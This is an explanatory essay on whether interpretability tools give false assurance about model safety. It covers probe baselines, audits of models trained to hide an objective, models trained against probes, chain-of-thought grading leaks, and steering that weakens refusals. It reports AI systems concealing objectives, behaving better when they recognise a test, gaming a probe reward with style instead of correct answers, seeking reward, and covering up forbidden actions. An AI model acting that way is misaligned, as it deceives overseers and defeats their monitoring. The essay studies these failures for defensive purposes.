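Suppose 10% of the models a developer might release are unsafe, and a detector that examines their internals clears 95% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it clears 855 safe ones. If it misses 40% of the unsafe models, it also clears 40 of those, so the chance that a cleared model is unsafe is 40/895, or about 4.5%. If it misses every unsafe model, the chance is 100/955, or about 10.5%. This is slightly higher than the 10% chance without the detector, because it flags only safe models.

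The developer sees the same clean reading in both cases and usually can't know the detector's miss rate for something like deception. A developer who thinks the two detectors are equally likely should estimate the risk at about 7.6%. Training a model on a detector's readings could also raise the miss rate without anyone noticing.

A useless reading does little harm unless people change what they do because of it. Suppose the developer also has behavioural tests that catch half of the unsafe models and never fail a safe one, and that the tests' errors are independent of the detector's.

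| Checks that the model passes (invented) | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Behavioural tests | 5.3% |
| Behavioural tests and a detector that misses 40% | 2.3% |
| Behavioural tests and a detector that misses everything | 5.5% |
| Only a detector that misses 40% | 4.5% |
| Only a detector that misses everything | 10.5% |

The risk barely changes if the useless detector supplements the tests, but it doubles if the detector replaces them. A clean reading could cause similar harm if it leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

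### Convincing results from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. It tested so many places that some were bound to match by chance, and it didn't correct for that.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test for language models. The researchers trained a probe on each layer of BERT, an early Google language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained model all did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies.

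This can happen because even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with words like "awful". The probe's accuracy then comes from the text, not from anything the model learned. BERT may still represent sentiment, and its later layers showed a trend in that direction, but the usual comparison with guessing couldn't establish that it does.

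Some findings pass this test. The researchers also trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160m. The numbers the model assigns to each token before the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did clearly better than 38%. So the model had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

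Other methods have the same weakness. The paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders found, in random networks, features that looked interpretable, and a proof that a family of causal methods can produce explanations for such networks.

A probe for deception could mislead a safety team if it actually detects words that tend to accompany deception in the training examples. It would score well on similar examples but fail to flag a model that deceives people in ordinary business language.

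### Several explanations for one behaviour

Researchers use causal tests partly to avoid such mistakes, but these tests can support several conflicting explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

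Many different parts of this network could reproduce its outputs perfectly on their own, and a single part often had several consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. The team also started with two different algorithms and looked for each in the network. Both got perfect scores, and each appeared in more than one place.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simpler example. Suppose components A and B both copy the same input, and the network acts if either is on. A researcher who switches off B finds that A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and might reasonably publish A as the explanation. But a developer who removes A to stop the behaviour will fail, because B still produces it.

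Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are equally simple. It does help to force A on while the input is off, because the network then acts, and an explanation consisting only of B predicts that it won't. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which experiments will tell the rival explanations apart.

Researchers have already run into this outside such toy examples. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right, but their methods were too different to compare. Lan and colleagues think such confusion is one reason people make little use of interpretability findings in medicine and autonomous systems, since nobody can certify that the findings are valid. That counts somewhat against Charbel-Raphaël's worry, because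 the problem in those fields seems to be too little trust. But a company that wants to release its own model has less reason to be sceptical.

### What an autoencoder's score can hide

A common way of scoring sparse autoencoders makes it easy to miss how much they leave out. In the GPT-4 test, inserting an autoencoder made the model perform as if it had been trained with a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the best autoencoders of the time usually did even more damage, and could reduce the equivalent compute to less than a hundredth. Tracing circuits requires inserting several autoencoders, which may do further damage.

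Bushnaq suspected that many people outside the field didn't realise this because papers often compare using the autoencoder with setting the activations to zero, which wrecks the model. Suppose a model's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 with the activations at zero, and is 2.4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder has then "recovered" 95% of the loss, since (10.0 − 2.4)/(10.0 − 2.0) = 0.95. But the last few tenths of error are by far the hardest to remove in training, so the missing 5% could include most of what separates a good model from a mediocre one. A safety team would therefore be badly wrong to read the score as the share of the model it had inspected.

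### Explanations in plain English

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, describe activations in English, which makes the results easier to use and perhaps easier to believe. The method trains two copies of a model. One turns a single list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's versions score between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than using the average activation.

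On its research page, Anthropic says its techniques for describing a model's internals in plain language make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. In its technical paper, it warns that these descriptions can contain false claims about the text the model was reading. The training reward does not require the descriptions to be true.

An independent researcher tried to measure the problem by training the tool on Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model. Training raised the score from 0.185 to 0.413. But an AI judge found that the original text didn't support about 90% of the specific claims in the descriptions, such as names, numbers and quotations. For example, a description might mention James when the text was about Mike.

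Oddly, the score depended heavily on these false details. It fell by 0.219 when the researcher replaced them with others of the same kind, but by only 0.072 when the researcher changed the general content and kept the details. In Anthropic's published versions, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103, an even larger difference. Training seems to have produced something like a code, in which a wrong name still helps the second copy rebuild the activations.

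The researcher then added a reward for details that appear in the original text. After 800 more training steps, the share of details that appeared there had risen from 12% to 42%, and the reconstruction was as good as before. So developers can probably reduce the problem. But the check looks only for exact matches and covers only claims about the text. Auditors mostly want to know what a model intends, and they have no text to check claims about intentions against. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly warns that the tool can hallucinate the thinking it is supposed to monitor.

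The 90% figure comes from one person's version of the tool, which scored much lower than Anthropic's, so it may not apply to the original.

### Blind audits with planted flaws

Audits of deliberately flawed models give better evidence about whether the tools help, because the organisers know what the auditors should find. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the system that rated its answers during training, even where that system favoured the wrong things. The model had also learned to conceal this objective. Four teams looked for it without being told what it was, and three found it.

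The team that failed had only regular API access, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* (2025), so it could send prompts and read the answers but not study the model's internals. The other teams could study both the internals and the training data, so we can't tell from the contest how much the internals helped.

The researchers then compared eight techniques, this time knowing the answer. Analysing the training data and analysing autoencoder features worked best, though keyword searches required knowing what to look for. Some methods that need no access to internals were also promising, such as asking the model to play a character other than its usual assistant. That character has the same knowledge but is less likely to hide it. The test was also easier than a real audit because the researchers had planted the flaw with specially written documents, whereas a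 real model might pick up a bad objective from many scattered influences.

In 2026, Anthropic tested its natural language autoencoders by having AI agents audit a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool were better at finding the root cause of the model's behaviour than agents with sparse autoencoders or no access to internals. So a tool that sometimes invents details can still help auditors, because they can check its leads by testing the model's behaviour and drop any that the tests don't support.

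A clean reading gives auditors nothing to follow up. Auditors in such a contest also have good reason to expect a flaw, so they keep looking. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, and someone has to decide when to stop. These contests are therefore good evidence that internal tools help people find problems, but much weaker evidence that a model is safe when people find none.

### Whether people trust explanations too much

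Experiments with simpler systems suggest that explanations can make people less critical. In a 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of flats with help from a statistical model. Some people saw how the model calculated its answer, while others saw only the answer. Those who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had more to take in. The same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

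In 2023, though, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. Most explanations of a model's internals make the answer harder to check, because checking a circuit can take an expert weeks.

None of these participants was an expert deciding whether to release a powerful model, so the studies are only indirect evidence. Experts know more about how the methods fail, but they may also have spent months on an explanation and want it to be right. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people prefer one coherent story and are uncomfortable when a question stays open. A circuit diagram that accounts for everything a team has tested could satisfy that preference and relieve that discomfort, even if other diagrams would account for the same tests equally well.

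### How much developers rely on internals

False assurance from interpretability does damage only if developers act on it. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Nanda called the most ambitious vision for interpretability probably dead and said he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. Early in 2026, after that interview, he did not yet trust any lie detector. MAIA, a student AI safety group at MIT, says on a course page that Nanda thinks interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one defence among several. A developer who agreed with him wouldn't release a model just because its internals looked safe.

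Anthropic now relies on studying model internals more than that might suggest. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that "interpretability is needed for present-day safety work." The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks by splitting them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words, and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has put a lot of work into investigating such incidents. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

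An investigation starts after something has gone wrong, so a mistaken explanation would mainly lead the developer to make the wrong repair. That could still be serious if the developer then believed the problem was solved. Monitoring is closer to the calculation above, because each time the monitor raises no alarm is in effect another clean reading.

Studying a model's internals can also correct false assurance from other sources, such as behavioural tests. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda discussed Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress this recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse in some of the tests, so the behavioural results alone had been a little too reassuring.

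Nanda's doubts may therefore still apply to release decisions, but they apply less to monitoring than they did at the start of the year. Part of Lindsey's reason for the change is worrying because it has little to do with how reliable the tools are. As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers may depend more on internals whether or not the new tools have passed demanding tests. In the invented example, if behavioural tests caught only one unsafe model in ten, the risk would be about 4% with the better detector and 9.5% with the useless one. The risk would then depend mostly on the detector's miss rate, which nobody knows.

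### Making a clean reading more informative

Random baselines are probably the easiest remedy. By luck alone, a result from the trained model would beat those from all 20 random copies 1 time in 21, just below the 5% threshold that scientists usually require. Some versions of the test need only one run of the model, so developers could use them on very large models too. Random baselines would catch a probe that only picks up words in the text, but not the two-component problem, because both explanations there describe something real.

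*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends stating what an explanation covers: which behaviour, on which inputs, how much remains unexplained, and which rival explanations still fit. For autoencoders, researchers could follow Bushnaq and report how much the autoencoder degrades the model, measured as lost training compute. A regulator who read that an autoencoder captured a tenth of a model's training compute would probably be more careful than one who read "95% recovered". But nobody can state how well an explanation covers a hidden trigger they haven't thought of.

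Google DeepMind's change of direction deals with some of this by testing methods on practical tasks, so that an explanation isn't accepted just because it sounds plausible. Nanda, Smith and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those have failed. The same team had earlier reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and ordinary probes were better at spotting harmful requests. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that testing this way selects for methods that beat the simple alternatives, whether or not they produce any understanding. A practical test can also mislead if it lacks a random baseline.

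Blind tests could measure the share of unsafe models that a detector misses, which is the most important number in the calculation. They would have to include many models. If a detector caught ten planted flaws out of ten, its true miss rate for flaws of that kind could still be as high as 26%, because a detector with that miss rate would catch all ten about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The organisers should also include models with no planted flaw, so that auditors can't assume there is something to find. Even then, natural flaws may be harder to detect than planted ones.

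Using several methods helps only if they fail in different cases. If two detectors each miss 40% of unsafe models and make their mistakes independently, two clean readings reduce the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 1.9%. If they make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 4.5%, the same as after one clean reading. McGrath's concern about shared assumptions applies to probes and sparse autoencoders, which both treat concepts as directions in the activations. Behavioural tests are cruder, but they don't depend on that assumption.

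Lan and colleagues want a public system that records which claims depend on which earlier arguments. If somebody overturned a finding about a circuit, people could see which safety claims relied on it. They also propose continuous review, in which researchers can post failed replications and criticisms long after a paper comes out.

If a developer owned the company whose tools it used to judge its models safe, outsiders would have good reason to want someone else to repeat the tests. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks in 2026 with Goodfire, an interpretability company, about an acquisition or a partnership.

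## What happens to a probe when a model is trained on its readings

A clean reading from a probe is weaker evidence if training rewarded the model for producing it. How much weaker seems to depend on how the developer uses the probe. In 2026 Goodfire rewarded a model for good readings and reported that its probes still worked afterwards. Two Stanford students tried something similar, and their model lost much of its ability to do the task.

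### Goodfire's hallucination study

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Checking a claim properly means having a large model search the web, which is too expensive to do throughout training. The team paid for such checks once, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and trained four probes on the results:

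- The claim finder marks the stretches of text that state a fact.
- The hallucination probe estimates whether each claim is false.
- The retraction probe grades Gemma's attempts to withdraw a false claim.
- The correction probe grades its attempts to replace a false claim with a true one.

When the hallucination probe flags a claim, Gemma decides in a separate conversation whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, then writes a matching response. The retraction or correction probe scores that response. The reward is this score multiplied by two others, for whether the text is readable and on topic. During training, the retraction and correction probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma.

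Training lasted about 360 steps. Computing rewards with the probes cost roughly $3,800 for the first 300 steps, and the team estimated that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

On 999 test prompts, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary, reports 58% fewer hallucinations with the full system. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
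|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions repair individual claims | 13 |

Most of the reduction depends on software that has to run alongside the model. The full system generates 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and uses the grading probes to pick the best. When the researchers left the corrections out of the answer as Gemma was writing it, the reduction fell to 31%. Gemma without this training achieved a similar reduction when they gave it the detection probes and inserted its corrections. Someone who downloaded only the trained weights would get the 10% reduction.

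The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on a test of general knowledge.

### In what sense the probes still work

To find out whether training had damaged the grading probes, the researchers used them to choose among the 32 responses, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's. The chosen responses were about equally successful either way, so the information that the probes rely on was still in the same place in the trained model's activations. The team ran this comparison on only one trained model.

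Goodfire draws a stronger conclusion, that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations." The experiment can't really support this, because the reward came from the frozen copy and the model gained nothing by changing its own representations. The representations stayed stable when nothing rewarded changing them, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether they or the behaviour would have been easier to change.

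The model could still have learned to write text that earned good scores from the frozen copy without repairing anything. Gemini, with web search, judged more of the repairs successful as training went on, which is decent evidence against this. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so an error shared by Gemini and the probes could have gone unnoticed. For this reason, the researchers checked some of the labels by hand.

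The reward used the two probes that grade repairs, but never the hallucination probe. On the trained model, 85 to 88% of the claims that the detection probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56 to 61% of the false claims. This is encouraging for developers who keep a detector out of training, but it doesn't test what happens to a detector when the developer penalises the model for the claims it flags. A developer who used a deception probe to train away deception would be penalising the model in this way.

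A model that is unsure of a fact can withdraw the claim, which Goodfire's reward encouraged. Deception is a harder case partly because a model that can't do the task honestly may have no such easy alternative to deceiving. Prasad and colleagues don't claim to have solved this, and they say further training might still teach a model to evade their probes.

All seven authors work at Goodfire, which advertises Silico below its summary of the results. The company does call the study "only a first data point".

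### The Stanford project

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, June 2026), a course project, reported a much worse outcome. The project used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on a number puzzle called Countdown. The model gets three or four whole numbers and a target, and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals the target. A short program scores the answer 1 if it is right, 0.1 if it is a readable but wrong equation, and 0 otherwise.

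The probe was trained on the model's activations at the point where the model finishes reasoning. Given one right and one wrong solution, it scored the right one higher about 98% of the time. The probe was very useful as long as the model wasn't trained on its readings. When the model wrote 16 solutions to each puzzle and the probe picked one, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the answer checker with the probe's score as the whole reward. They did two runs of 100 steps each, one starting from a model already trained with the answer checker and the other from a model trained only on examples.

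| Starting model | Probe's average score | Answer checker's average score | Accuracy on new puzzles (first answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained with the checker | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 | 55% → 24% |
| Trained only on examples | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 29% → 7% |

By the end, the probe rated nearly every solution as correct. The models had learned to write in a style that used to go with right answers, full of phrases like "step by step". The researchers counted seven such habits. After ordinary training, 15% of solutions showed at least three of them, compared with every solution from the second run. In one solution from that run, the model had to make 25 from the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68, and it offered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

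The students also report that the probe's direction started to affect the model's answers. Before this training, steering along the direction changed accuracy no more than steering in a random direction did. Afterwards, at one strength, steering along it gave 25.3% accuracy, against 17.0% for a random direction. The difference is about eight of the 97 test puzzles, and the random direction did better at twice the strength, so it could easily be chance, though the collapse is far too large to be.

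### Why one model improved and the other collapsed

Goodfire kept its frozen copy the same throughout training. Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded theirs from the latest version of the model each round, so a change in the model's own activations could raise its reward a round later. Reloading may have made things worse, but it probably wasn't the main problem, because the model raised its reward mostly by changing its style, which would probably have scored well with a permanently frozen copy too.

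The difference in tasks seems to matter more. Gemma could earn a good score by withdrawing a doubtful claim. In Countdown, Qwen had to find an equation, which it often couldn't do, and it was much easier to write something that looked like a good solution. Nanda's condition was that evading the signal must be harder than learning the intended behaviour, and Countdown doesn't meet it for such a small model.

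The probes also learned from different examples. Goodfire's grading probes learned from good and bad repairs and could use activations from the whole repair. The Stanford probe read a single position, and it learned from solutions in which tidy style and correct answers tended to go together. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest rewriting all the solutions in the same neutral prose before training the probe, but they haven't tried it. Goodfire's extra scores for readability and relevance may also have helped, though neither measures factual accuracy.

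Nobody has varied these things one at a time, so this is partly guesswork. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is another run from the Stanford project, in which the students multiplied the probe's score by the answer checker's score and trained with the same probe and number of steps. A wrong answer in the favoured style could earn at most 0.1, while a right answer with a probe score of 0.5 earned 0.5. The model did not collapse, and its accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% when trained on the checker's score alone, though that difference might be due to chance.

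They got a similar result, 59.8%, when the probe only chose which four of every eight solutions the model would learn from and the checker still supplied the reward. They also suggest using the probe only to estimate how well the model's other attempts at a puzzle are going, so that each attempt's reward can be compared with a sensible average. In theory, training then wouldn't reward the model for getting good readings from the probe, but they haven't tested this.

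Multiplying the probe score by a score for correctness is safer than adding the two, because a high probe score then can't make up for a wrong answer. In the GSM8K experiment, adding a score from a raw direction hindered the model. But multiplying requires an independent check of the answer, which developers usually don't have for deception.

### Using internals without rewarding a clean reading

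Two techniques from 2025 use a model's internals to shape what it learns without scoring its answers with a probe. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues describe the first in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They look for directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts, and remove them while the model trains. If *h* is a list of activations and *v* is such a direction with length 1, the model continues its computation with

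h − (h·v)v

which has nothing left along *v*. The model therefore has to learn the task without that concept. After training, the researchers stop removing it.

They tried this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Removing the unwanted concepts reduced such answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was learning. Nanda, a co-author, has since described the method's success more modestly.

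The other technique is preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors*. It adds an unwanted trait's direction to the model's activations during training. To find the direction for a trait such as sycophancy, they prompted a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtracted the second set of average activations from the first. They tested the method on two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using training data that would normally make a model malicious, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. Steering during training kept these traits from growing much, and it damaged general abilities less than steering away from the traits after training.

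They also used the directions before training. By measuring how far the training texts pointed towards a trait, they could predict which data would produce that trait, so a developer could remove those texts first.

Neither technique rewards the model for a clean reading, so training doesn't directly favour whatever a detector misses. Both could still make a detector less reliable. If a model has learned a task with one direction missing, a probe that reads that direction may be a poor test of what it learned. Both teams judged success by the models' answers, which avoids this problem only for traits that show in the answers.

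### Traits that spread without a reward

Training can change what a probe reads even when no reward depends on the probe. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

*T* is the average level of some trait across a model's answers, and *s* is the trait's score in one answer. A training step makes that answer ω times as likely.

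The covariance accounts for changes in what the model writes. Suppose half of its answers contain a stock phrase, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The phrase then rises from 50% to 60% of answers, even if the reward doesn't depend on it. The last term accounts for changes in how the same answer scores. For a phrase this term is zero, because training doesn't change whether a given text contains the phrase. For a probe it may not be zero, because the trained model can have different activations for the same text. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model removes the last term but not the covariance.

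The team tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions had been right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. The equation predicted this change closely. The team also tracked some sparse autoencoder features, but trained only the layers above those the features were read from, so the features' scores for a given text couldn't change.

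Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It predicts that if a developer spreads the same amount of compute over more varied tasks, training will increasingly favour strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking reward. This makes sense because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, unlike a trick for one kind of puzzle. By the same reasoning, a developer who used one deception probe in the reward for thousands of different tasks might make scoring well on that probe a generally useful strategy. The Stanford result came from a single task, Countdown, so it may not capture this danger.

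The evidence that models learn to seek reward is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that when OpenAI's o3 believed its grader and its users wanted different things, versions from later in training sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this and found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

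### How a held-out signal leaks into training

Developers can keep a detector out of training only if they know what their reward depends on. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally let rewards depend on chains of thought they meant to protect. Such mistakes are easy to make, but because chains of thought are text, these cases aren't evidence of how activations respond to training.

Anthropic disclosed one such accident in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of training episodes, the system that scored the model could see the model's chain of thought. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood also counts a separate, much smaller error with Opus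 4.6, and a case with Opus 4 in which Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether it wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought.

OpenAI found its own cases after building a system to scan past training automatically. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the answers. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had not measurably changed the grader's scores, and that a standard measure of how well the chain of thought reveals a model's behaviour had stayed about the same.

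Redwood Research finds this fairly reassuring in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, but describes a change the investigation could have missed. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected answers, or about 15 in every million answers overall, and the grader marked only those down, the model might learn to stop mentioning it while the general measure stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. It also warns that training on a model's answers can change its chain of thought indirectly, so hiding the chain of thought from the grader may not be enough.

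Simple checks would have caught the larger errors. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including none of them (0.92¹⁰⁰). Random inspection is nearly useless for a leak like the smaller one at Anthropic, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. For such cases, Redwood suggests changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

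The same idea should work for a probe. A developer could replace its readings with random numbers and check that neither the rewards nor the choice of training data changes.

### Safeguards for training on a probe

The Goodfire study gives some support for running probes on a frozen copy of the model, since the model improved and the grading probes kept working. But using a frozen copy doesn't prevent undeserved scores for style, which seem to have been the main problem at Stanford. An old copy may also grade less accurately as training makes the model's text less like anything the copy used to produce, and a developer who updates the copy loses part of the protection.

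There is less evidence that separate held-out detectors keep working. Goodfire's hallucination probe was still useful on a model that had trained on the two grading probes, but those probes measured something a little different, and training put little pressure on the model to evade any of them. Other experiments have produced obfuscation when training pushed hard enough against a detector, and developers need to know whether other detectors still work when that happens. Yeung and Ramaswamy could have tested this by training a new probe on their collapsed model and checking whether it still separated right answers from wrong ones, but they report no such test.

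It also helps to keep a copy of the model from before the probe enters the reward. At that point training hasn't rewarded the model for evading the probe, so it is the best time to measure how often the model misbehaves and how much of the misbehaviour the probe catches. Later, the developer can run both models on the same text and compare the probe's readings, as Goodfire did when it tested its grading probes. A stronger check is to repeat the training and compare the results. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its measure of the chain of thought, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

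An occasional independent check of the answers would have given early warning in the Stanford experiment. In the run that began with the better model, the probe's score and the checker's score were almost equal at step 30. By step 40 the probe's score was 0.69 and the checker's was 0.53, and by step 60 they were 0.95 and 0.39. Anyone comparing the two could have stopped training while the model still had most of its ability. For deception, the nearest equivalent is probably to practise on a model with a planted deceptive habit, because its developers know when it is lying, but neither experiment included such a model.

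## Whether published findings help attackers more than defenders

An interpretability paper that shows where a model computes a safety behaviour also shows attackers where they could disable it. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a steering method that can make a model more resistant to a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past its safeguards. But steering in the opposite direction may make the model less safe. The truth direction that Marks and Tegmark found was just as easy to reverse.

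The danger depends on how much access an attacker has. Anyone can alter the internals of an open-weight model. With a closed model, an attacker has to steal the weights or find a weakness in another model that the closed one shares. Future models might also learn from published papers how their developers try to catch them misbehaving.

### What research on refusal adds for open-weight models

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and people have used research on refusal to remove this behavior from open-weight models. This is probably the clearest case of interpretability helping attackers. How much harm the research added is less clear, because attackers could already remove refusals another way.

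That other way is fine-tuning, training a finished model a little further on new examples. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakened it by accident. That study came out a year before the best-known paper on how models represent refusal. Other researchers have since found that even random changes to a model's activations can weaken its refusals, so attackers don't always need to know which changes to make.

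Published findings may still save attackers money or effort, but none of the steering studies discussed here compares the costs. One person can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered weights with everyone else, so any saving matters less than it would if each attacker had to remove them separately. If fine-tuning costs $500, a method based on internals costs $5, and 10,000 people download the altered model, the cheaper method saves about five cents per user.

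For current open-weight models, the research on refusal probably made little difference to what a determined attacker could do. That could change if developers learned to make models that resist harmful fine-tuning. Attackers would then need a way around the protection, and a published account of how it works might provide one.

According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that other companies could release models as capable as its Claude Mythos, with fewer protections, within 6 to 12 months. If one of those models had open weights, removing its refusals would help attackers much more than removing an open model's refusals did in 2023, whichever method they used.

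### Harmless steering that weakens refusals

Interpretability can also help attackers who know nothing about it, if a developer steers a model for an innocent reason and accidentally weakens its safeguards. Xiong and colleagues tested this by steering three open-weight models either to refuse fewer harmless requests or to answer in JSON, a standard data format. They then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

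Steering Llama-3-8B to be more compliant reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 2% to 38.5%. Harmful answers also increased when the steering was not meant to reduce refusals. Steering Llama-2-7B towards JSON, which is unrelated to safety, raised its share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74% and its harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%.

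These figures are for plain requests. When the researchers used an automated jailbreak on Llama-2-7B, it succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 95% with compliance steering and about 89% with JSON steering. The simulated attacker could only send prompts and read the answers, so a closed model could also become easier to jailbreak if its developer steered it.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, in which they steered six models with 3 to 32 billion weights towards traits such as openness and sycophancy. Depending on the trait and the model, the success rate of attacks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 points.

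A trait's effect depended on how far its direction overlapped with one associated with refusal, and the trait's meaning was a poor guide. For one type of jailbreak, this overlap explained at least 85% of the differences between traits in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. Among the Qwen models, the larger ones were more sensitive, which is worrying because the most capable models are much larger than any the team tested.

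Removing the overlap from the steering direction is not enough, because refusal depends on several directions. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead searched for the part of each steering direction that weakened refusal. Their search had to preserve the intended effect of the steering and avoid making the model refuse more harmless requests. The table gives the average success rate of harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, when Li and Kasneci steered the model towards three traits.

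| Model | No steering | Steering | Steering, obvious repair | Steering, learned repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The learned repair made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering and kept most or all of the intended effect. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits on the search in a test on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points, so the model was "safe" mainly because it refused almost everything.

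In this case, understanding internals has helped defenders more than attackers. Developers were already steering models, and without this research they might not have noticed the damage from steering. Xiong and colleagues advise testing the steered model before release, not just the original. Developers can avoid much of the damage this way, without any interpretability.

### What an attacker can do with a closed model

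Attackers who can only send prompts to a closed model can't edit its activations, so they can't apply research on refusal that way unless they steal the weights. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says that a highly sophisticated state might have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic doesn't think such states currently prioritize this.

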